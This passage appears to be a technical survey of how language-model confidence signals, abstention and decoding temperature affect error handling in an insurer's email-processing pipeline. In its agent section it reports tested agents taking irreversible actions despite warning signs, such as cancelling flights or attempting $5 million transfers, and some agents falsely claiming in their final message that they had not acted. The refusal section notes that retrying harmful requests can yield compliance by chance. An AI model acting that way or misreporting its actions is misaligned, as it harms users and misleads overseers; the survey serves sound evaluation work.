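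Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the target. If it's hidden, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best for some unstated penalty, so their ranking depends on an undeclared choice. If targets are stated, one model can be best at all of them by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the target. They call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can test for it by comparing error rates at different targets. They don't claim existing models have it. The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad, and although a benchmark may have to do this, an insurer doesn't.

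*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a related remedy that changes the reward in training. The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer, and a Brier penalty is subtracted from the usual reward for being right. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $q^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest at $q = p$, so misstating the confidence in either direction lowers the expected reward. The paper reports that this improved both accuracy and calibration, whereas rewarding only right answers often made calibration worse. With a stated confidence, unlike a built-in habit of abstaining, an operator can move the threshold when the stakes change without retraining the model.

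Operators who can't retrain a model can still put the payoffs in the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on factual questions, and fitted thresholds with the corrected Clopper–Pearson bound. The fitted threshold was often as lax as under the alternatives, or slightly laxer, but the system did not accept more answers because the prompt also changed how much uncertainty the model reported. An insurer that rewrites the prompt should therefore refit the threshold, even if the model is the same.

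## Experiments on confidence signals

The number of errors a threshold removes depends on the confidence signal it uses. Researchers have tested signals based on a model's token probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question, its statements about itself and its internal activity. Most rank right answers above wrong ones better than chance. None is best on every task, and all miss some errors that the model makes with full confidence.

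### Measuring the ranking

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose the insurer's component sorts three emails correctly, with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two wrongly, with scores of 0.90 and 0.60. That makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.80 against 0.90, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

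AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers stopped as the threshold moves. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. An insurer that can send at most 5% of its correct answers to clerks needs to know how many errors the signal catches at that limit, and two signals with the same AUROC can catch different numbers.

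### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal comes with the answer itself. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the few likeliest candidates for each token. A program can compute their entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The storm email has probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the three categories, which gives an entropy of 1.2 bits. The entropy would be 0 if one category had all the probability and 1.58 if all three had equal shares.

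*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) averages token-level entropy over all the tokens in an answer. The calculation needs only a short list of candidates for each token. In 180,000 tokens from the open model Mistral Small 3.1, the ten most likely candidates typically held more than 99.99% of the probability. If the model is uncertain about one digit in a long sentence, however, averaging in the confident tokens around it dilutes the signal. The trained version of the score therefore also uses the highest values in the answer, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

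Token entropy rises when a model splits probability between two wordings of the same fact, which is harmless, but stays low when the model assigns high probability to a false statement.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers. With fixed categories, if eight answers out of ten are "home", the agreement is 80%. Free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words, so semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, groups them by meaning before comparing them.

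Suppose the insurer's software asks five times which policy covers the broken garage door, and gets these answers:

- Your home insurance covers it.
- This falls under the home policy.
- Home insurance.
- Your motor insurance covers it.
- The motor policy.

The first three form one meaning and the last two another, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The formula is the same as before, here with natural logarithms:

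$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 \approx 0.67$$

Treating each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 1.61, the maximum for five answers, even though the answers have only two distinct meanings. A four-to-one split between those meanings would give 0.50, and five answers with the same meaning would give 0.

Answers can disagree without any of them being wrong. One test question in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) is about the size of a criminal jury, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as right because jurisdictions differ. Pawar and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group answers whose lists are similar enough. This grouping can also go wrong. On handwritten cheques, one misread digit changes the amount but hardly changes the list, so answers with different amounts can end up in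 the same group.

### Combining token and meaning signals

Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, published the broadest of these comparisons in September 2026. They tested 13 methods on seven sets of questions with four models, usually sampling ten answers per question. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token score | CoCoA | Trained combination |
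|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Facts from several articles | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

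Graded similarity skips the grouping step and computes entropy from how similar the answers are. The token score adds the average token entropy to a measure of how much the model's confidence varies between samples. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, which is too few to compute entropy, so the score in this table reflects only the variation. CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about one answer by how much that answer differs in meaning from the samples. The last column shows one of three variants of a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds of signal.

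Standard semantic entropy was close to useless on four of the seven sets. Even a signal with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. Across the 26 combinations of model and question set, the trained classifiers were best or tied for best in 11 and within 0.05 of the best in 20. CoCoA led or tied in seven, and the token score led in five. These differences are uncertain because each set had at most 200 questions (the regulatory filings had 30) and the leader's confidence interval always overlapped at least one other method's.

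An insurer with a few hundred labelled emails could sensibly start with a trained combination. With too few labels for training, it could use the token score or CoCoA, but it would still need some labelled emails to set the threshold. The ranking of methods also changed with the model, so an operator who switches models should repeat the comparison.

### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers fall into one group, so it ranks a repeated error alongside the most reliable answers. Pawar and colleagues measured zero entropy for 39% of hallucinated answers to the ambiguous questions and 99% of those on the financial summaries. If the insurer's component makes 100 errors and 39 of them have zero entropy, those 39 still go through even if the insurer hands over every email on which the samples disagree at all. Stopping them with this signal would mean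 handing over every email.

Token probabilities help identify some of these cases. When all the answers fell into one group, the typical wrong answer had a less certain token score than the typical right one on six of the seven sets. But depending on the set, 21 to 56% of these wrong answers had a more certain score than the typical right answer.

Some of the apparent agreement probably comes from the grouping step. On the financial summaries and the cheques, graded similarity reached 0.75 and 0.77 with GPT-5.4, while semantic entropy was at chance, so the samples must have differed in ways the grouping discarded, such as a digit or a name. When a component extracts amounts or policy numbers, it is safer to compare them character by character.

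### Checks from outside the model

An external check uses information that the model did not supply. If the component returns the same wrong policy number ten times, its confidence signals may all indicate high confidence, but a lookup in the insurer's database can still reveal the error. This works only for facts that someone has recorded, which excludes the right category for a new email.

A second model can act as a judge of the first model's answers. Moslonka and colleagues used a judge model to label answers as right or wrong, and it agreed with human labels on 1,275 of 1,333 answers (95.7%). That judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the two matched. A judge in the insurer's system would have no answer key, so the figure can't be carried over. Giving it the policy document to compare with the draft would bring it closer to the tested conditions. Without such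 a document, the judge relies on what it learned in training, and it will approve the first model's error if it learned the same misconception.

Detectors of unfamiliar input measure only how far the question lies from the inputs used in training or calibration. They would probably flag the email about the boat on the ferry, but that distance doesn't show whether the model will handle it correctly. Saeed and colleagues missed more of their error targets when they added such a measure to their risk score, as described above.

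### Asking the model how sure it is

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed showing a model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and using the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. They found that, with a suitable prompt, this number was better calibrated in larger models. An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, which works even when the interface hides token probabilities.

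Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Its raw token probabilities were far too high, and the researchers corrected them by dividing the log-probabilities by 4.1, a number fitted on 1,000 other questions. With that correction, a raw probability of 99% becomes about 57% if the other three options share the remaining 1% equally.

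In a separate call, each model rated how likely its own answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, these ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the corrected token probabilities did. The two signals were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). Token probabilities are therefore the better basis for a threshold where they are available.

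### Telling a model when to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether a model can apply the threshold itself. They first gave GPT-4o a fifth option, to decline, and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one). It declined 56.6% of them and was 69.1% accurate on the rest, only about five points higher than before. A threshold in ordinary code should do much better. The corrected token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If they ranked these 1,000 questions that well, answering only the 434 with the highest confidence, as many as GPT-4o answered, would have given an accuracy of at least 81%.

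In another experiment, the prompt stated the threshold. The model had to estimate its chance of being right without printing the number, answer if the chance was above a given percentage, and otherwise decline. The researchers varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Abstention rose with the instructed threshold, but GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. Leaving out a small term for the difficulty of the question, their fitted curve puts the instructed threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at

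$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50}$ equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's was 46%. The switch was also gradual. With 80% confidence and an instructed threshold of 60%, where it should always answer, the curve gives a 61% chance that it declines. With the insurer's threshold of 92%, it would decline more than half the time even at 100% confidence.

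The other models had different biases. DeepSeek weighted its own confidence and the instruction roughly equally, while Gemma weighted the instruction more heavily than its own confidence.

Gemma's abstention rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, where the model should decline nearly everything, 13 of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention. The main experiment used the paraphrase that worked best, so its Gemma results reflect a well-chosen prompt.

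To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers measured the average difference in Gemma's internal activity between confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. Shifting the activity in one direction cut abstention from 28% to 7%, and shifting it in the other raised it to 66.5%. The models therefore use something like confidence when they abstain. They apply a stated threshold less reliably, so an operator who can read a confidence score should apply the threshold in code.

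### Stopping during generation

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so using one normally means running an open model. When Kumaran and colleagues fitted probes to Gemma's activations just before it answered, the probes (AUROC 0.59) separated right from wrong answers no better than token probabilities did (0.62).

Probes do better when the model writes out its reasoning, because the activations change as a solution goes well or badly. The stopping rule in *Knowing When to Quit* (April 2026) applies a probe to these activations at every token. To train the probe, the researchers had a model attempt many math problems, marked each final answer right or wrong, and attached that label to every point in the solution. The probe learns to estimate, from a partial solution, the chance that the final answer will be right. Generation stops as soon as the estimate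 falls below a threshold equal to the value of the fallback, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1.

The experiments used two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. With the threshold set so that it abstained on 90% of problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. For Qwen, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The alternatives decided only once whether to abstain, either before generation or at a fixed point early in it. One asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly, which was often no better than never abstaining.

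The gain on easier problems was smaller. On grade-school mathematics, where the models got 87 to 88% right, abstaining on a tenth of the problems raised accuracy to 92%. A perfect confidence score would have raised it to about 97%.

Rejecting a problem before writing anything saves the most tokens. At a 10% abstention rate, the stopping rule saved 63 to 86% as many tokens as a probe that did this, and at 90% it saved 92 to 95% as many. On average, it stopped solutions before the halfway point. The abstention rate stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of its target.

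The researchers acknowledge in their theory that the rule abandons some solutions that look hopeless halfway but would have recovered. Their proof that the rule beats a decision at a later fixed point applies only when such recoveries don't happen. A probe trained on the grade-school problems did nearly as well on the competition problems as one trained on the competition problems.

### Questions without an answer

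The experiments so far mostly concern questions that have a right answer. An insurer also receives emails that nobody could process as they stand, such as a claim with no date or policy number. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. Some unanswerable questions had false premises, some had no known answer, and some lacked necessary information, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is not stated. To make unanswerable mathematics problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing.

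Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average across DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from. The decline appeared even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models answered more questions correctly. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern.

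The reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in reasoning models, which show internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but do not abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers during training causes this, which fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that such scoring encourages guessing. A system prompt listing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little loss of precision.

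These models are now old, and two pairs are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning training. More recent tests show that abstention can improve between model generations, though not in every family.

### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures guessing on factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

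$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not answered}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, not that half of its answers were wrong.

On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest hallucination rates are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%, give or take six points for rounding. The firm's reports from October and November 2026 give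 rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

The rate can change quickly between model generations. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at maximum effort on the earlier version of the test.

An insurer choosing a model also needs to know its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. Ignoring partly right answers, Fable 5.2 answered about 91% of the questions and got 13% of those wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. It must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it answered. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining almost everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. When Jackson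 and colleagues published the benchmark, a model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero and placed fourth among the 36 they tested.

### Agents that should stop or ask

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to look up and cancel a booking. It may discover a reason to stop only partway through, when some of its actions can't be undone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a failing tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent should complete one task, and for the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so agents that always act or always refuse score zero.

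The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and abstained on 59.1% of those they shouldn't. They did best when a necessary tool was missing (67% of pairs correct) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). They were no more likely to abstain on tasks that would change data than on tasks that only involved retrieving information.

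Newer Claude models abstained correctly 13 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and newer Gemini models 22 points more often. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models completed more tasks but abstained less well. Each model attempted each task only once, and several models now have successors.

The failures fall into three groups with different consequences:

| Outcome when the agent should have abstained | Share of runs |
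|---|---|
| It refused or asked, and took no critical action | 59.9% |
| It took no critical action but didn't say why | 17.8% |
| It carried on as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| It acted, and its final message claimed that it hadn't or asked for guidance | 2.6% |

The second row is a silent stop, which does no direct harm but does not trigger the fallback. The last row covers 115 runs. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

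In 74% of the failures that depended on information from tools, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output and continued anyway, so more careful searching would not have prevented them.

The agent's final message is also weak evidence of what it did. Liu and colleagues had a judge model read that message and separately checked the tool-call record for critical actions. The judge accepted all 115 false claims as abstentions, while the check of the record caught 98 of them. An operator can make the same check before the action happens. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint before each tool call that blocks the call when a detail, a verification or the authority to act is missing, and sends the case for clarification, further checks or handover.

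## Experiments on temperature and other decoding settings

Developers often advise setting the temperature to zero when a component has to be reliable. In tests, this usually has a small effect on accuracy, and the effect differs between models. It makes answers more repeatable, though not perfectly so. This makes errors harder to detect for any system that looks for disagreement between repeated answers.

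### Accuracy

Renze and Guven found in 2024 that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no significant difference on multiple-choice problems, but the models they used are long out of date. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest recent test and used 172 billion tokens. Thirty-five open models answered questions about documents that a program had generated from a database of invented facts, so software could check every answer. Some questions were about people or things not in the documents, and any specific answer to those counted as a fabrication. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures.

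Counting every combination of model, document length and hardware separately gives 90 comparisons:

| Measure | Best at 0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding facts in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Fewest fabrications | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The counts are weak evidence for that, because they compare a temperature of zero with the best of three other settings. If temperature had no effect, zero would have the fewest fabrications in only about a quarter of the comparisons, or 22 to 23 of them, but it had the fewest in 42. A simpler explanation is that some models fabricate a little more as the temperature rises and others a little less.

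The differences were also small. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the shortest in the test, a model's best and worst temperatures were typically about 2 percentage points apart in overall accuracy, although the gap reached almost 9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. In Roig's results at the same length, choosing the temperature and hardware with the fewest fabrications instead of those with the highest accuracy lowers the fabrication rate by a median of 0.2 points and by 3.5 points at most. The choice of model matters far more, since accuracy ranged from 25% to 97% across models.

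Temperature had a larger effect on endless loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Under greedy decoding, the model keeps repeating itself once repetition becomes the most likely continuation. With documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B looped on 14% of questions at temperature zero, 6% at 0.7 and 2% at 1.0. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 looped on 2.6% at zero and 0.05% at 1.0. Most models rarely looped at 32,000 tokens, so loops are unlikely to affect an insurer that processes short emails.

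Loops do less harm than fabrications in a fail-fast system, because ordinary code can detect a reply that has hit the length limit. Loops reduce coverage, but no wrong answer reaches the claims software. A second attempt at temperature zero would probably loop again, so the system should retry at a higher one or go straight to the fallback.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test. Four open models each answered the same 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged. The questions concerned facts on which sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, and an answer counted as complete if it gave every documented version. Each model's share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point between the two temperatures.

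Pan and colleagues asked the same questions at both temperatures, so they could use McNemar's test, which looks only at questions whose result changed. If temperature has no effect, about as many answers should improve as get worse. None of the four models showed a significant imbalance. Rerunning a model could matter more than changing its temperature. Qwen3.6-35B gave 16.0% complete answers at temperature 1 in this test and 17.0% in the main evaluation, apparently with the same settings.

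Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*. Six models read descriptions of mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, and wrote programs to simulate them. Each program had to match an expert's version in structure, parameters and numerical results. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. The score of Ministral-3 14B, the weakest model, fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at 1. Two Gemma 4 models barely changed. The others also got worse as the temperature rose, except gpt-oss 20B, which got worse at low reasoning effort but better at medium effort.

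Several differences between these tests could explain the results, including the length of the output and how much a single mistake matters. If a program contains 250 tokens at which only one choice is right, and sampling at temperature 1 picks a wrong token 0.1% of the time at each, then 22% of the programs that greedy decoding would get right will contain at least one error. That is enough to lower a success rate from 54% to 42%. A short factual answer has far fewer tokens at which such an error can occur.

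Another difference is how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Suppose the insurer's component gives "home" a well-calibrated probability of 70% and "motor" 30%. Greedy decoding always answers "home" and is right 70% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 sometimes picks the less likely category, so it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With probabilities of 99% and 1%, sampling loses only about one percentage point. Temperature therefore has little effect on a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at almost every step, which may be why it didn't affect the Gemma models.

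Reasoning probably matters too. A model that writes out its reasoning can correct a bad step, while greedy decoding can get stuck in a poor line of reasoning. Pan and colleagues enabled reasoning by default, whereas Gerstmayr and colleagues mostly switched it off. In their main evaluation, Pan and colleagues also used the recommended settings for the Qwen and Gemma models, which include a top-p of 0.95. This removes the least likely tokens even at temperature 1.

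The effect of temperature can also depend on the rest of the system. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements. Without any checks, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the average number of detected errors per résumé from 2.48 to 1.80. With the full set of checks, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.24. Both changes could easily be due to chance, because the first is smaller than the uncertainty in the averages and the second is a rise from three errors to six across all 25 résumés.

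A temperature of zero is a sensible default for a component that returns a short label without reasoning. The developer's recommended temperature is a better starting point for a reasoning model, if the interface still lets the operator choose. The operator can run a few hundred labelled inputs at both temperatures and count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

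### Why zero still gives varying answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same input often gives different outputs because the raw scores can vary slightly between runs.

Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100 and 0.4, rounds the result to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips keep more digits, but they add up millions of products for every token.

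The order of these additions can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and many programs split the arithmetic differently for batches of different sizes. The insurer's email can therefore get slightly different raw scores at noon and at midnight. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, the model can choose the other one, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that token.

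In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced varying outputs at temperature zero to batching. They sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

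They then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of the new code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Settings that only make a chip repeat its arithmetic exactly for the same batch don't solve the problem on a shared server, because the batch keeps changing. A random seed, the number that fixes the random draws, doesn't help either, since greedy decoding makes no draws. Storing answers and reusing them gives perfect repeatability, but only for inputs identical to ones the system has already seen.

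This variation does little harm to the insurer's category label. "Home" and "motor" can swap places only if their probabilities are almost equal, so neither can be much above 50%, and the email goes to the clerk under any strict threshold. If an email's score is almost exactly at the threshold, the component may answer it one day and the clerk the next, but it is a borderline case anyway. Longer texts are more vulnerable because they contain more near-ties, and the threshold may not be applied to each one.

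Roig found larger differences between servers. At temperature zero, Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 24.0% of the trap questions on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 6.4% on one type of hardware and 14.4% on another, a much larger difference than most effects of temperature in the same study. Roig suspects the cause was the software that ran the model, since one version was about two months older than the other. An operator who updates this software should therefore check the threshold again, even if the model and its settings are the same.

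### Refusals that change from run to run

Safety refusals can also vary at zero. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each answer was a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label:

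| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Lower temperatures clearly made the labels more consistent, but 5 to 12% of requests still got mixed labels at temperature zero. Part of this inconsistency came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen measured the judge's inconsistency on requests where all five answers were identical, character for character, because any difference in their labels must come from the judge.

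For Llama, 643 of the 876 requests had five identical answers at temperature zero, and the judge gave mixed labels for only one of them. For Qwen 2.5, only 154 requests had five identical answers, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at zero were therefore judge noise. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would have produced about 51 mixed labels by itself. This estimate is rough because answers that never vary may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Larsen couldn't run this check for the other two models.

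Across all four temperatures, 24.9% of requests got more than one label. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, and the figure falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. Labels varied most on requests for copyrighted text, where the boundary is unclear, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same label.

In 454 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once in 20 attempts. Larsen estimates that half of these would take an average of two attempts or fewer to get a compliant answer. Software that automatically retries after a refusal could therefore get a compliant answer by chance. That would do no harm if the model had wrongly refused a legitimate claim, but the software can't tell wrong refusals from correct ones, so it should send refusals to the fallback instead of retrying them.

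The models Larsen tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters and are several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current models, though the method still does. For Llama, a single answer at temperature zero matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0. An operator who tests refusals at a high temperature therefore needs several answers to each request.

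### Keeping doubt visible

Repeatability is a problem for systems that detect errors by asking the same question several times, as semantic entropy does. For the email to which the component gives "home" 70% and "motor" 30%, greedy decoding will answer "home" five times out of five. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for an email on which the model has no doubt. If the probabilities are right, 30% of such answers are wrong, and this check will catch none of them.

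Raising the temperature makes the doubt visible again, but it also creates disagreement about easy emails. The table gives the chance that five answers include at least one disagreement, for the doubtful email and for one where "home" has 99%:

| Temperature | "Home" at 70% | "Home" at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 83% | 5% |
| 2 | 91% | 38% |

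If the insurer sends every email with any disagreement to a clerk, it misses three-quarters of the doubtful emails at a temperature of 0.3, while at a temperature of 2 it also sends more than a third of the easy ones. The best setting in between depends on the mix of emails and the cost of each handover.

Top-p and min-p can also hide the model's uncertainty. At temperature 1, a top-p setting of 0.7 keeps only "home", because its 70% probability is enough to reach the threshold. A min-p setting of 0.5 also removes "motor", because its 30% probability is less than half of 70%. With either setting, every sample will be "home", even though the temperature looks suitable for sampling.

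Pawar and colleagues tested their detectors at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that whether a higher temperature helped depended on the type of question. On ambiguous questions, the trained combination of token and meaning signals had an average AUROC of 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.46 at 1.2, which is no better than chance. On questions that required facts from several articles, its average AUROC was highest at 1.2, at 0.71, compared with 0.63 at 0.5. Each set had only about 200 questions, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.71 could be due to chance.

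Higher temperatures may have helped the detector on the questions about several articles by making the samples disagree more often. As the temperature rose, the share of these questions on which all the samples had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79%. This doesn't explain the results on the ambiguous questions, where the detector did best at the temperature with the most agreement. Nobody can yet predict the right temperature from the type of question, so an operator has to find it with labelled examples and refit the threshold whenever the temperature changes.

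The insurer can take the system's answer from a separate call at temperature 0 and use five samples at temperature 1 only to measure disagreement. This gives it the accuracy of greedy decoding and a usable signal, but requires six calls per email.

Token probabilities can preserve the signal with a single call. According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface and the widely used program vLLM typically compute the reported probabilities from the raw scores, before applying the temperature. "Home" therefore still gets 70% for the doubtful email when the component runs at temperature zero. With Falcon 3 10B, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed the AUROC of Moslonka and colleagues' trained detector by less than one percentage point.

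Some interfaces may work differently. If the reported probabilities reflect the temperature setting, changing it can move an email across the threshold, as in the earlier storm email example. An operator can check by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the probabilities reported for the first token. They should be almost the same if the interface uses the raw scores. Later tokens are unsuitable for this test because they depend on what the model has already written.

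Even raw probabilities may hide uncertainty when a model reasons before it answers. By the time it writes the label, its reasoning may already have concluded "home", so that label gets a probability close to 100%, even though another run might have concluded "motor". Repeated runs at a temperature above zero can reveal this uncertainty.

### Temperature scaling is a different thing

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but it corrects the confidence that a system reports and has no effect on which tokens the model writes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised it for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017).

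The operator first collects raw scores for labelled examples. Software then tries different values of $T$ and keeps the one that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. Formally, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p_i(T)$$

where $p_i(T)$ is the probability of the right answer to example $i$ after dividing the raw scores by $T$. A value above 1 means the model was overconfident. Dividing all the scores for an email by the same number never changes which category comes first, so accuracy stays the same.

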